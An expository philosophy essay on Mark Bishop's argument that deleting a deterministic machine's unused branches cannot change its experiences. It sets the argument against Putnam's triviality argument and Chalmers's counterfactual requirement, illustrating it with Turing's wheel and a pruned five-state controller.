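# Can removing machine states that are never entered change experience? Bishop's argument against counterfactual conditions on conscious computation

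## What is a machine state that is never entered?

Suppose a deterministic machine has experiences as it runs a program on an input fixed in advance. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that deleting every part of the program this run never uses would leave those experiences exactly as they were, because the machine would still go through the same states in the same order.

An experience here is what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as seeing red. Bishop usually uses the philosophical term "phenomenal state". Mark Bishop, who worked on cybernetics at the University of Reading, wrote the paper as a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers holds that a thing carries out a computation only if it would also have responded in the right way to inputs it never received. If Bishop is right, that condition may matter to what counts as computation, but it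 makes no difference to experience. The dispute is about parts of a machine that are never used, which a very small machine can illustrate.

### Turing's wheel

Bishop borrowed his example from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which describes a wheel that clicks round through 120 degrees once a second. Someone outside can stop the wheel with a lever, and a lamp lights in only one of the wheel's three positions.

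The three positions are the machine's *states*, q1, q2 and q3. The position of the lever is its *input* and the lamp is its *output*. Each second the wheel makes a *transition*, and staying put under the brake counts as one. A *transition table* sets out the next state for every combination of state and input:

| | Wheel in q1 | Wheel in q2 | Wheel in q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake off | moves to q2 | moves to q3 | moves to q1 |
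| Brake on | stays in q1 | stays in q2 | stays in q3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

That makes six transitions, two for each state. The wheel's next state depends only on its current state and the input, not on its history or the lamp. As Turing pointed out, anyone who knows the starting state and the inputs can therefore predict every later state. He added that small errors in measuring such a machine do not grow into large ones, whereas they may when someone tries to predict an avalanche.

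Turing called machines like the wheel "discrete state machines". The abstract version is more commonly called a *finite-state automaton*. It consists of a finite list of states and a table giving the next state for each state and input. Turing wrote that "strictly speaking there are no such machines", since everything really moves continuously. A brass wheel passes through every angle between q1 and q2, but the table leaves those angles out. This simplification is safe as long as the resting positions are too far apart for anyone to confuse them. Bishop treats the state labels as the product of an arbitrary mapping from physical positions to names. Swapping the names q1 and q2 throughout would not change the wheel.

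### What one run leaves idle

Now fix the input. Someone sets the lever before the start and does not touch it again, and the wheel runs through seven moments, t1 to t7. The single sequence of states it passes through is its *trace*. Two settings of the lever and three starting positions allow six traces:

| Start | Brake off throughout | Brake on throughout |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | q1 q2 q3 q1 q2 q3 q1 | q1 q1 q1 q1 q1 q1 q1 |
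| q2 | q2 q3 q1 q2 q3 q1 q2 | q2 q2 q2 q2 q2 q2 q2 |
| q3 | q3 q1 q2 q3 q1 q2 q3 | q3 q3 q3 q3 q3 q3 q3 |

In the proof copy of Bishop's paper, the brake-off trace from q2 ends in q1, which is a misprint. The wheel cannot stay in q1 with the brake off, so the last state must be q2.

If the brake stays in one position for the whole run, the three transitions for the other position, half the table, are never used. Two arrows lead out of each state, and the lever determines which one the wheel takes, so fixing the lever leaves only one arrow in use. In Bishop's phrase, knowledge of the machine's input has "collapsed its combinatorial structure", meaning that the next state now depends only on the current state, rather than on a combination of state and input. Chalmers (1996) makes a related point in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, observing that an automaton without input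 has almost no structure and that adding input is what allows its path to fork.

With the brake off, only a loop remains, from q1 to q2 to q3 and back to q1. For a limited period, Bishop replaces this loop with a line of seven states, one for each time from t1 to t7, each leading only to the next. He says the machine now works "like clockwork". The line is not quite the same machine as the loop, because it stops after t7, when the loop would continue, and it needs seven states where the loop needed three. Bishop therefore claims his result only for a finite period.

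A fixed input can change from one step to the next. For example, someone could decide beforehand to leave the brake off for two steps, put it on for two, and take it off for two more. Starting from q1, the wheel then goes through q1 q2 q3 q3 q3 q1 q2. This run uses four of the six transitions and leaves out braking in q1 and braking in q2. Unlike the constant runs, it includes a state with two different successors, since q3 leads twice to itself and once to q1. No loop drawn on three states could reproduce that without a lever, but the line can, because each of its places stands for a moment as well as a state. Bishop's general statement allows for this, since his input is a list of values, one for each moment of the run.

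Talk of states that a machine "never enters" is slightly loose, because a machine can enter all its states and still leave some transitions unused. The wheel does this when the brake is off. With the brake on from q1, it uses one of its six transitions and never enters q2 or q3. Bishop's wording shifts between states and transitions. In *Dancing with Pixies*, an earlier treatment of the same material, Bishop writes of "non-entered machine states" but also of sections of a program that the computer does not execute. In an ordinary program, unentered states and unused transitions tend to occur together. For example, a test for whether a square is red has one path for yes and another for no, and a run on a red square enters none of the states that lie only on the path for no. The word *branch* can cover both cases if it means a transition, or a series of transitions, that a machine takes on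 some inputs and not on others.

Over six steps, even the wheel has 192 possible runs, because the lever can be worked in 64 ways from each of three starting positions. Any one run leaves the other 191 as mere possibilities. Bishop remarks that a run passes through only a small subset of a machine's potential states, which for a real computer is an understatement. Turing put the number of states open to the Manchester computer of his day at about 2<sup>165,000</sup>, a number nearly 50,000 digits long. A machine that had entered a billion new states every second since the universe began would have entered fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>.

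### Computation and experience

Machine states are connected to experience by *computationalism about experience*, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for having an experience. Chalmers sets out the general claim for minds, that there is some class of automata such that anything implementing one of them has a mind. Suppose a robot's program makes it see red when its camera faces a red square. According to computationalism, any other hardware running that program in the same way would see red too. Bishop uses the example of a processor built from toilet rolls, which alludes to the computer of toilet rolls and coloured stones described by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Bishop's processor would pass through the same computational states as an Intel chip, only more slowly, so a computationalist has to accept that it would also see red if it ran the robot's program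 in the same way. Bishop does not hold this view himself, but assumes it to see what follows.

*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. Turing's wheel implements its table because its positions correspond to states and its movements correspond to transitions. *Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, frames the general problem as saying what must hold for a physical step from p1 to p2 to implement a computational step from s1 to s2. Philosophers have given several answers. Some require the correspondence to cover only the steps the system actually takes, while others require it to cover every step in the table, and this is the difference that matters for Bishop's argument.

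We can use another term, *supervenience*, to state what experience depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) uses the slogan that A-properties supervene on B-properties when "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Its example is a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical make-up of the canvas. Who painted it does not supervene on that make-up, because El Greco painted only the original.

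Almost everyone in the philosophy of mind accepts that experience supervenes on the physical in some sense. According to the same entry, this includes even followers of Descartes, who take mind and body to be separate substances. Bishop and his opponents can agree on this but disagree about which physical facts count. The question is whether two machines that go through the same events must have the same experiences, or whether their experiences could differ because the machines were ready to do different things, even though neither did them.

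A *counterfactual* expresses this kind of readiness. It is a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot", and adds that, despite the name, the condition in a counterfactual can turn out to be true. Every entry in a transition table has the same conditional form. For example, if the wheel were in q2 with the brake off, it would move to q3. That condition comes true in some runs but not in others. Bishop's argument concerns only the entries whose condition never comes true during the run.

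### What the machine did and what it would have done

The trace of a run is a complete record, at the level of states, of what the machine did in that run. Determining what it would have done on other inputs requires the whole table, which no single trace supplies.

Two machines can go through the same states and still differ in what they would have done if the input had been different. Suppose we build two of Turing's wheels and saw through the brake on one, so that its lever still moves but stops nothing. If both start in q1 with the lever at "off" and nobody touches them for seven moments, both go through q1 q2 q3 q1 q2 q3 q1, and both lamps light at t3 and t6. Someone watching the wheels and lamps could not tell which had the working brake, but the lever would have stopped only that wheel. Chalmers points out that everything that implements a given automaton goes through a certain sequence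 of states under given conditions, but not everything that goes through that sequence implements the automaton.

How much this matters depends on the account of implementation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, which passes through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 are labelled 0, and T+1 and T+3 are labelled 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, as does a simple device that flips between 0 and 1 at each step. If implementing a computation requires only that the states that occur match those of the computation, the rock has implemented the device's computation. If it also requires the right counterfactuals, the rock has not, because the same rock at temperature T in the evening may well cool down instead. The philosopher Hilary Putnam based an argument against computationalism on a similar labelling.

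Some abilities plainly seem to depend on counterfactuals. A machine might be meant to light a lamp when someone types a word of a certain language. If the lamp would have lit for any string of letters, the machine does not recognise such a word when it lights the lamp. Peter Fletcher, a computer scientist at Keele University, raised this objection in discussion with Bishop, against the idea that going through the right states is enough. In *Dancing with Pixies* Bishop replies that the objection confuses recognising a word with having an experience. He maintains that experience does not depend on what the machine would have done with other words, but leaves open whether recognition does.

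## Why did computationalists make unused branches part of a computation?

Computationalists made unused branches part of a computation because, without them, almost every object would compute almost everything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this conclusion in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed to prove that every ordinary open system realizes every finite automaton. An *open system* is an object, such as a rock, that exchanges energy with its surroundings and so keeps changing state. If Putnam was right, a rock carries out whatever computation a brain carries out. Computationalists would then have to credit the rock with a mind or give up their theory, and Putnam thought they should give up the theory. Philosophers call this a *triviality argument*, because implementing a computation would explain nothing if nearly every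 object did it.

### Labelling a counter

Putnam's proof needs an object that never returns to an earlier state. He argued that ordinary objects, such as a rock, qualify if their states include every physical detail, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach all of them and slightly change each one from moment to moment. Bishop replaces the rock with a simpler object, a counter that only goes up, like a car's milometer. Over six moments it reads c1, c2, c3, c4, c5 and c6.

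Bishop matches this counter to an automaton that cycles through three states, as Turing's wheel does with the brake off. He labels the counter's states c1 and c4 as q1, c2 and c5 as q2, and c3 and c6 as q3.

| Moment | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | t6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter reads | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | c6 |
| Label | q1 | q2 | q3 | q1 | q2 | q3 |

Under these labels the counter goes through q1 q2 q3 q1 q2 q3, as the wheel does. Putnam's own example used an object observed from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He divided the period into seven one-minute stretches and labelled the object's state A in the first, third, fifth and seventh, and B in the other three.

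The labelling seems arbitrary, since c1 and c4 share only the name q1, but Chalmers does not rest his case on this objection. He doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out such groupings, and whether something has a mind should be an objective matter. Bishop (2004), in *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, adds that every computer depends on labels. In one common family of chips, 0 volts stands for "false" and 5 volts for "true". In another convention, −15 to −3 volts stands for "true" and +3 to +15 volts for "false". Measuring the voltage does not reveal which convention applies.

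Still, the match depends heavily on how the readings are labeled. There are 729 ways to give six readings one of three labels each, and together they produce every possible sequence of six labels. Turing's wheel can go through only 96 of those sequences, however someone works its lever. The counter can be labeled to match the other 633 just as well, so the match shows only that the counter never repeats a reading.

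Other philosophers reached similar results without Putnam's method. John Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Ian Hinckfuss had earlier imagined a pail of water in the sun, with so much going on among its currents, bacteria and molecules that it might briefly happen to run a human being's program. Unlike Putnam's argument, in which the labels guarantee a match, Hinckfuss's example depends on coincidence.

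### From a robot to a cup of tea

Bishop turns this into an argument about experience, the *dancing-pixies argument*. He claims less than Putnam did. He does not need every object to implement every automaton, only to go through the trace of one particular automaton on one particular input, for a limited time. His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a robot has experiences between t1 and tk purely because its computer runs a certain program on a certain input.
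2. The hardware makes no difference. Anything that goes through the same computational states has the same experiences.
3. With the input fixed in advance, only one path through the program remains, so the run is a single line of states.
4. Over the same period, any open physical system also goes through a line of states, none of which repeats and each of which leads to the next.
5. Putnam's method of labelling pairs the states in the second line with those in the first. Under those labels, any open physical system goes through the robot's computational states in the right order.
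6. Any open physical system therefore has the robot's experiences.

The pixies are these unwanted experiences, which would be "dancing everywhere". Bishop does not believe in them. He finds panpsychism, the view that experience is present throughout matter, implausible, so he rejects the supposition in step 1. In his 2004 version the object is a cup of tea, and if a robot is happy purely because of the states its program goes through, the tea is happy too.

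The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had complained that a similar device of Searle's was "not science", since nobody can write the labels until the run is over and its states are known. Bishop replies by running the robot twice, from the same starting state and with the same input. The robot is deterministic, so it goes through the same states both times, and anyone can write the labels before the second run. It would be odd if the robot had experiences the first time and lost them the second time because somebody knew its states in advance. This answers Hofstadter's complaint about timing, but the list of labels still works for only one input and would be useless if the robot's camera faced a green square on the second run.

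### Strong conditionals

Chalmers's reply to Putnam starts with how to read a transition table. "If the system is in q1, it goes to q2" can report that q2 came next every time the system was in q1. It can also mean that the system would go to q2 whenever it was in q1, however it had got there. Chalmers calls the second reading a *strong conditional* and compares it to a law of nature. If a force appeared between two bodies only from 12:00 to 12:07 today, because of some unusual circumstance, that would not be a law of gravity.

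His account of implementation uses only strong conditionals. A physical system implements an automaton if there is a mapping from its physical states and inputs to the automaton's that satisfies a condition for *every* entry in the table: if the system were in a state and receiving an input that map to that entry, this would cause it to enter a state that maps to the right successor. Outputs must match as well. This *counterfactual requirement* covers even the entries that a run never uses.

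Putnam's rock fails this requirement in two ways. The first concerns the transitions it actually makes. The rock is an open system, so a passing lorry or a change in the weather could have sent it into a state that has no label. Putnam had argued that someone could predict the rock's next state from its current one, but only if they also knew what would happen at its surface in the meantime. Chalmers objects that using this information is illegitimate because it comes close to being told the answer. Bishop's cup of tea has the same weakness. He imagines a "Tea God" who can predict every later state of the tea from its initial state and the conditions at its boundary, but Chalmers had ruled out that kind of information eight years earlier.

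In *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (1995), Ron Chrisley, a philosopher of cognitive science, made the related criticism that Putnam relied on too weak a notion of causation. Putnam had borrowed this notion from mathematical physics and illustrated it with an example. Suppose that Smith can either drop a stone on a glass while his face twitches, or do neither. Someone who knows all the physics can then predict the breaking of the glass as reliably from the twitch as from the dropping of the stone, and the equations do not distinguish between the two. Ordinarily, though, we would say that only the stone breaks the glass. Chrisley gives the example of a Turing machine animated on a computer screen. The pictures follow one another in the right order, but no picture produces the next, so the screen only depicts a Turing machine.

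The second failure is that Putnam's method labels only the physical states that occur during the run. If the automaton also has a state C that leads to D, and the run reaches neither, no state of the rock corresponds to C. This would not matter if the table only recorded what happened, because "every time the rock was in C, it went to D" is true of a rock that was never in C. A strong conditional also requires that some state of the rock correspond to C and that the rock would go to D if it were in that state.

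Putnam anticipated the appeal to counterfactuals. To say what would have happened if the rock had not been in a certain state, we must pick out the possible situations most similar to the actual one, and he thought "most similar" was too vague to settle anything. Chalmers's conditionals avoid this difficulty because they cover all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in a given state, whether or not they resemble the actual one.

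### How much a clock and a dial can do

Bishop's counter supports counterfactual transitions better than the rock does. If it had been in c4 at t1 instead of c1, it would have moved to c5, which is the right transition because c4 is labelled q1 and c5 is labelled q2. A counter is also reliable, so the worry about disturbance doesn't apply. Chalmers says the same is true of most ordinary objects, because most contain something that works as a clock, such as a source of radioactive decay. Bishop quotes this admission to extend his argument from counters back to rocks.

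Chalmers then repairs the second failure too, on Putnam's behalf. Give the object a *dial*, meaning a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. A mark on a rock will do. Take an automaton with no input and four states, in which A leads to B, B to A, C to D and D to A. A run that starts in A never reaches C or D. The labels can nevertheless cover them:

| Clock reads | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
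|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B | A |

During the run the dial stays at 1. If it had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D and then to A, as the automaton's table requires. Every entry in the table now has its strong conditional, apart from a small problem when the clock reaches its last reading. Chalmers solves this by letting the clock run forever. He concludes that every object containing a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no input.

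This concession restores nearly all of Putnam's result. Chalmers can accept it because he thinks automata without input, whose paths never branch, were never suitable for describing a mind.

### What changes when there is input

A counter labelled to match Turing's wheel with the brake off would not match it if someone used the lever to put the brake on. If they had done so at t3, when the wheel was in q3, the wheel would have stayed in q3, but the counter would have gone on to c4, whose label is q1. Putnam proposed that marks on a rock could stand for the input and output, but this does not solve the problem, because a different mark would not have changed what the rock did next. Bishop concedes in *Dancing with Pixies* that Putnam's proposal would let someone write "two" and "two" on one side of a rock and "four" on the other, and say that the rock had added them.

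The number of possible input histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the lever is on or off at each of ten steps, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, histories. Each produces its own trace on the wheel, so a counter labelled to fit one trace doesn't cover the other 1,023 histories. A robot's camera with only ten black-or-white pixels could deliver 1,024 different images at each step, which makes 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, histories over ten steps. A counter labelled to fit one trace would still cover only one of them.

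The wheel meets the requirement easily because its six transitions and working brake cover all 1,024 histories. A mechanism with the right structure needs little extra to meet it, whereas an object whose match depends on labels needs a new coincidence for every history.

Chalmers shows that an object with a dial and an *input memory* can still be labelled so that it satisfies every strong conditional about the states. An input memory is a record of the object's inputs, so each possible history leaves the object in a different state. To match the wheel, each record gets the label of the state the wheel would have reached after that history. If the wheel starts in q1, "off, off, on" gets the label q3 and "off, off, off" gets q1. Over ten steps there are 2,047 records to label, including the blank one at the start. The dial handles any states that no history reaches. If the object also gives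 the right outputs for all possible inputs, it implements the automaton.

A rock does not give the right outputs, so panpsychism is no longer a threat, but the result is still awkward. Chalmers compares a machine that prints 0 whatever number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. With an input memory and a dial added, the first machine counts as implementing the second's computation, although it never tests whether a number is prime. By the same reasoning, two people who behaved alike in all circumstances would have to be mentally alike if each carried a video camera and a dial.

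### States made of separate parts

Chalmers blames the simplicity of the states. In an ordinary finite-state automaton, a state such as q1 has no internal structure. A brain has billions of neurons, each with its own state and each affecting some of the others. He therefore introduces the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of components that can vary separately. For each component, the table has a rule that determines its next value from the input and the current values of the components. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify.

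For example, suppose three switches are arranged in a ring, and at each step every switch takes the position its left-hand neighbour had. There are eight combinations of positions, and if we treat these as eight unstructured states, we get an automaton with no input. "On, off, off" leads to "off, on, off", then to "off, off, on", and back again. The three combinations with two switches on form a similar loop, while "all on" and "all off" each lead to themselves. A clock and a dial with four settings can imitate this automaton.

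A clock and dial cannot imitate the three-switch machine as a combinatorial-state automaton, because the clock has no second switch that could be flipped on its own. Chalmers requires each switch to have its own physical region. Defining "second switch on" as a long list of clock readings and dial settings would break this rule, because all three switches would then have the same physical basis, the clock and dial. He points out that without the rule, anything that implements the simple automaton would also implement the structured one. The structure also lets him describe people who are blind, deaf and paralysed. Even if they receive no input, it is still true that if one neuron in their brain had been in a different state, another would have responded differently.

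An input memory does not solve the labeller's problem this time. Each region would need its own record, and because what a region should do next usually depends on the others, it would have to copy the records of all the regions at every step. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are 3<sup>100</sup> (about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>) times as long as at the start. Chalmers remarks that such a system would soon be larger than the known universe. The records would grow even faster for a brain, which has far more than three parts.

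Bishop's summaries of this result are a little misleading. In *Dancing with Pixies* he says that even the most trivial automaton with input would soon need a system with more states than there are atoms in the known universe. That may be true, but a system can have many possible states without being large. After 266 steps of two-valued input, an input memory could be in any of about 10<sup>80</sup> states, a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet the memory need only be a strip with 266 marks. Only automata whose states have separate parts would need an impossibly large system. This difference does not weaken Bishop's argument much, because he asks for only a single trace, which avoids the growth in both states and size.

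Chalmers thinks that the monstrous copying system, which is still logically possible, should not count as an implementation, but he leaves open which further condition would exclude it. He also suspects that the rule about separate regions is too strict, since an ordinary computer with virtual memory moves a component from one place to another as space becomes free. He accepts that rocks compute, because everything implements an automaton with only one state. He claims only that very few things implement a complicated combinatorial-state automaton, and that whether a given thing does so is an objective question.

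### Is the requirement more than a way to keep rocks out?

Computationalists have offered independent reasons for this condition, which would be suspect if it served only to avoid an unwelcome result. Chrisley argues that a computational description should let us predict what a system will do as well as describe it. Anyone who knows that a wheel implements Turing's table can say what it will do if the brake is applied in five seconds. Someone who labels a rock's states after they occur can always make the labels fit, but learns nothing about what the rock will do next.

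Chalmers includes unused branches because he thinks a description of a person has to cover more than what the person actually did. If things had gone slightly differently, the person would have responded differently, whereas a videotape of the person's life would not. He writes, "Cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way".

The philosopher Jack Copeland tried to solve the problem by restricting how a device's states may be labelled. In *What is computation?* (1996), he held that a device computes when an algorithm, together with a supporting architecture, stands in the right modelling relationship to it. He thought the main task was to separate standard models from nonstandard ones, and that doing so would answer several objections to computational theories of mind. In 1998 Matthias Scheutz, a cognitive scientist then at Indiana University, replied with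 a counterexample that extends an idea of Putnam's. He argued that, under a certain interpretation, walls compute even on Copeland's definition. Excluding every deviant labelling by definition is evidently difficult, as Chalmers's trouble with his copying system also suggests.

Chrisley reports that even Searle came to accept that his wall would not run every program under a causal and counterfactual notion of computation. But Searle thought a deeper problem remained, because he held that computation exists only relative to someone who interprets an object as computing. Chrisley answers that how an object is actually interpreted depends on the observer, but whether anyone could interpret it that way under strict enough conditions also depends on the object.

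### Why the requirement stands in Bishop's way

The counterfactual requirement blocks the dancing-pixies argument between steps 5 and 6. The tea may go through the robot's states under some labelling, but it does not implement the robot's program, because if a green square had been in front of the camera, the robot would have gone through different states and the tea would not have. Computationalism holds that anything implementing the right program has experience, so it does not imply that the tea does.

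Bishop cannot avoid Chalmers's conditionals by fixing the input. They describe what the wheel's brake would do if someone used the lever, and the wheel still has that brake when nobody touches the lever. Bishop also cannot satisfy the conditionals by finding an object whose states can be labelled to fit them, because for a program whose state has many parts, that object would have to be larger than the universe.

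Bishop has to show instead that the other 1,023 histories make no difference to experience, whatever they contribute to computation. The reasons Chalmers and Chrisley give don't rule this out, because they concern cognition, prediction and explanation, not what it is like to see red. Chalmers describes his account of implementation as the easy half of the story. The harder half is to show that minds arise from the properties a computational description picks out, a claim he considers plausible but not obvious.

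A computationalist can dismiss the tea example at once, so Bishop starts from a robot that fully meets the counterfactual requirement. He then removes its unused branches one at a time until only the trace is left. If the robot's experiences survive, they did not require the whole program.

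## How does the pruning argument run?

Bishop starts with a robot, R1, whose program copies in fine detail the functional organisation of something known to have experiences. He takes this specification from Chalmers, who holds that anything organised like a human brain at a fine enough grain has the same experiences as that brain, whatever it is made of. Chalmers therefore has to agree that R1 has experiences. Bishop keeps a bright red square in front of the robot's camera for the whole run. The robot repeatedly reports the square's colour, and both sides grant that it sees bright red.

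Bishop then looks for the points in the run where a different input would have sent the program down another path. At each one he deletes a path that the run did not take. In his 2004 example, the program goes from state A to state B if the input is greater than 0, and otherwise from A to C. The input is 1, so he replaces the rule with "go from A to B". He repeats this *pruning* until no branches are left. The final robot, R2, is a *wind-up system*, which goes through one fixed series of states whatever its camera picks up.

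Bishop confusingly uses the name R2 for two different machines. He introduces R2 as a robot that takes its states from an open physical system, such as a rock, under Putnam's labels, and then treats it as what remains of R1 after pruning. Pruning R1 doesn't make it take its states from such a system, so a further argument has to connect the two machines.

### A small example

A controller with five states can show what pruning does, although nobody would think it has experiences. At each step, its camera detects a red square, a green square or no square. If it detects red, the controller checks once more before its speaker plays the word "red". It reports green without a second check, and waits if there is no square. The middle columns of the table give the next state for each input, and the last column gives the next state after the controller is pruned for a red square.

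| State | Red square | Green square | No square | After pruning, on any input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Check | Say green | Wait | Check |
| Check | Say red | Look | Wait | Say red |
| Say red | Look | Look | Look | Look |
| Say green | Look | Look | Look | (deleted) |
| Wait | Look | Look | Wait | (deleted) |

With a red square in place for seven moments, the original controller goes through the states Look, Check, Say red, Look, Check, Say red, Look. Its speaker says "red" at t3 and t6. The controller uses three of the table's fifteen entries and never enters Say green or Wait.

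Only Look and Check are branch points, because Say red leads back to Look on every input. Each has two unused branches, so pruning takes four deletions:

1. Delete the branch from Look to Say green. Look now leads to Check on green as well, and nothing leads to Say green, so that state goes too.
2. Delete the branch from Look to Wait.
3. Delete the branch from Check back to Look on green.
4. Delete the branch from Check to Wait. Nothing leads to Wait any more, so it goes too.

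Each deletion changes what the controller would have done with a different input. Given a green square, the original controller would have reported "green". After the first deletion, it would have alternated between Look and Check without reporting anything, and after the third, it would have reported "red". After the fourth, it would have reported "red" even with no square there. But with the red square in place, the trace and the two reports are the same at every stage.

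Pruning, as Bishop describes it, gives a machine different counterfactuals rather than none. The pruned controller would still have gone from Look to Check if the square had been green, but it no longer has the set of counterfactuals that the original table requires.

### The argument in steps

Bishop presents the argument as a story about a series of robots. Set out as premises and conclusions, it runs as follows:

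1. R1 is deterministic and its input is fixed in advance, so only one trace is possible.
2. Each deletion removes only a branch that this trace does not use, so the resulting robot goes through the same trace.
3. Whatever a robot never uses during a run makes no difference to its experiences during that run.
4. Each robot in the series therefore has the same experiences as the one before it.
5. The series is finite and ends with R2, so R2 has the same experiences as R1.
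6. R2 does not meet the counterfactual requirement, because it would have gone through the same states whatever was in front of its camera.
7. A robot can therefore have R1's experiences without meeting the counterfactual requirement, so the requirement is false for experience.

The conclusion does not refute computationalism, because the right computation could still be *enough* for experience even if R2, which no longer carries out R1's computation, has the experience too. But computationalists could no longer use the counterfactual requirement to rule out experience in the cup of tea.

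### Which premise carries the weight?

The first premise is partly a stipulation and partly a factual claim about the machine. Bishop stipulates that the input never changes, but a real camera's readings vary slightly even when the scene stays the same. *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?* (Bishop, 2009) suggests two solutions. An engineer could disconnect the camera and write the values for bright red directly into the robot's memory, or simulate the whole experiment with a virtual robot in a virtual room. A computationalist can hardly object to the simulation, because the virtual robot's program would go through the same states.

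The argument can also be applied if R1's program uses random numbers, so that the same input can lead to different traces. Bishop answers that any such machine can be split into a source of random symbols and a deterministic automaton that takes those symbols as input. Over a finite run, numbers from an ordinary computer program can replace the random source without any statistical test detecting the change. If the replacement affected the robot's experiences, those experiences would depend on where the numbers came from and not on the computation. Once the numbers are known in advance, they become part of the fixed input, and pruning can go ahead.

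The premise about deletion is true of the program by construction, as the five-state controller shows. Whether it also holds for every physical event in the machine is an empirical question, because deleting a branch from a real computer may also remove the test that chose between branches.

The argument depends most on the third premise, that unused parts make no difference to experience. This is a philosophical claim, and asking the robots would not settle it. R1 and R2 both report a red square because the reports are part of the trace, so R2 would say "red" whether or not it saw anything. In the 2002 paper, Bishop defends the premise mainly by arguing that if it were false, code the computer never executes would have a direct causal influence on what the robot experiences, which he finds implausible. In *Dancing with Pixies*, he goes further and calls this "a form of dualism".

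This is a weak defence of a premise that the argument relies on heavily. A computationalist who accepts the counterfactual requirement for experience already believes that experience depends partly on what a machine would have done. The third premise simply denies this, and calling the computationalist's view implausible doesn't show that it is wrong.

Deleting the branches one at a time adds no logical support. If unused parts make no difference, Bishop could delete all of them at once and reach R2 in a single step. He deletes them gradually because anyone who rejects that premise must then explain what happens to the experience along the way. Either it fades over many deletions or it vanishes at one of them, though each deletion removes only something the robot was not using. Bishop adapted this from Chalmers's *fading qualia* argument, which raises the same question about a brain as chips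 gradually replace its neurons.

### The damaged camera link

Chalmers objected to this borrowing when he and Bishop discussed it in North Carolina in 2001. In Chalmers's own argument, the last system in the series is as responsive to its input as the first. Bishop reports him as saying that R2, which has lost that sensitivity, "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop replied with a second case, in which R1 keeps its whole program but is cut off from its surroundings.

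R1's camera sends its pictures to an image store, a piece of memory that holds each picture as a set of numbers. Suppose the link between the two is damaged so that the store always holds a red square. R1 will now report a red square even if someone holds up a green triangle, so it is as insensitive to what is in front of it as R2 is. But its program has not changed, and it reads the same numbers it would read in front of a real red square. Bishop concludes that its experience has not changed either, and compares it to a person's hallucination of red. Insensitivity to input therefore cannot, by itself, be what deprives R2 of experience.

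The verdict on the damaged robot is plausible, since people see colours in dreams with their eyes shut, but it doesn't extend to R2. With the same damage, the five-state controller would still have all fifteen entries in its table, and it would say "green" if someone wrote "green" into its image store. The counterfactual requirement concerns how a program would respond to whatever input reached it. Pruning removes that capacity to respond, while a broken link leaves it intact. Chalmers can therefore agree that the damaged robot sees red and still deny that R2 does.

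Bishop notes in a footnote that pruning changes the machine and keeps its data constant, whereas the damage changes the data and leaves the machine working as designed. He still uses the case to dismiss the complaint about R2, without saying why the difference should not matter.

Bishop (2009), in *Why Computers Can’t Feel Pain*, tries to close this gap with four robots, each with a red card in front of its colour sensor. The sensor's reading goes to a memory location, which holds 255 for red light and 0 for darkness. Each robot's program reads the number and takes one path if it is 0 and another if it is not. The robots differ only in how the number gets there:

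| Robot | Why the memory location holds 255 |
|---|---|
| A | The sensor is working and detects the red card |
| B | A red light shines on the sensor permanently |
| C | The sensor is faulty and always gives 255 |
| D | An engineer has wired the memory location so that it always holds 255 |

All four robots execute the same instructions on the same number, so Bishop argues that if A sees red, the others do too. So far the example repeats the case of the damaged link. He then adds an *optimising compiler*, which translates a program into machine instructions and makes it more efficient. Such a compiler will replace a test like "is 11 greater than 10?" with a plain instruction to continue, because the answer never changes. Bishop says it would do the same to robot D's test, since the number is always 255. Robot D would then lose its unused branch. If it also lost its experience, what a robot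 experienced would depend on which compiler its makers had used, which Bishop considers absurd.

The comparison with ordinary optimisation is misleading. A compiler normally deletes a branch only when no input could lead to it, so the program responds to every input as before. Robot D's unused branch is unreachable only because of the wiring. If an engineer reconnected the memory location to the sensor and switched off the lights, the original program would take the path for darkness and the optimised one would not. Removing that branch is therefore an ordinary case of pruning, and anyone who says it cannot affect experience is assuming the premise that Bishop needs to defend.

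### How the argument changed between 2002 and 2009

Bishop first used pruning to answer an objection Chalmers had made to him at a conference in Brussels in 2000, that a rock lacks the right counterfactuals. *Dancing with Pixies* addresses this as the last of three objections to the claim about rocks. Bishop borrows a setting from Chalmers, in which R1 is at a basketball game among shouting fans, looking at the players' bright red uniforms. He concludes that R1 and R2 must have the same experiences "if phenomenal states are purely physical phenomena".

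Pruning is the main new contribution of *Counterfactuals cannot count*, which Bishop published in December 2002. Bishop no longer uses the basketball game or the word "dualism", and he states the conclusion without the condition that experiences are purely physical. Omitting that condition makes the argument look stronger than it had been, because Chalmers, whose theory of experience is explicitly non-reductive, need not accept the condition.

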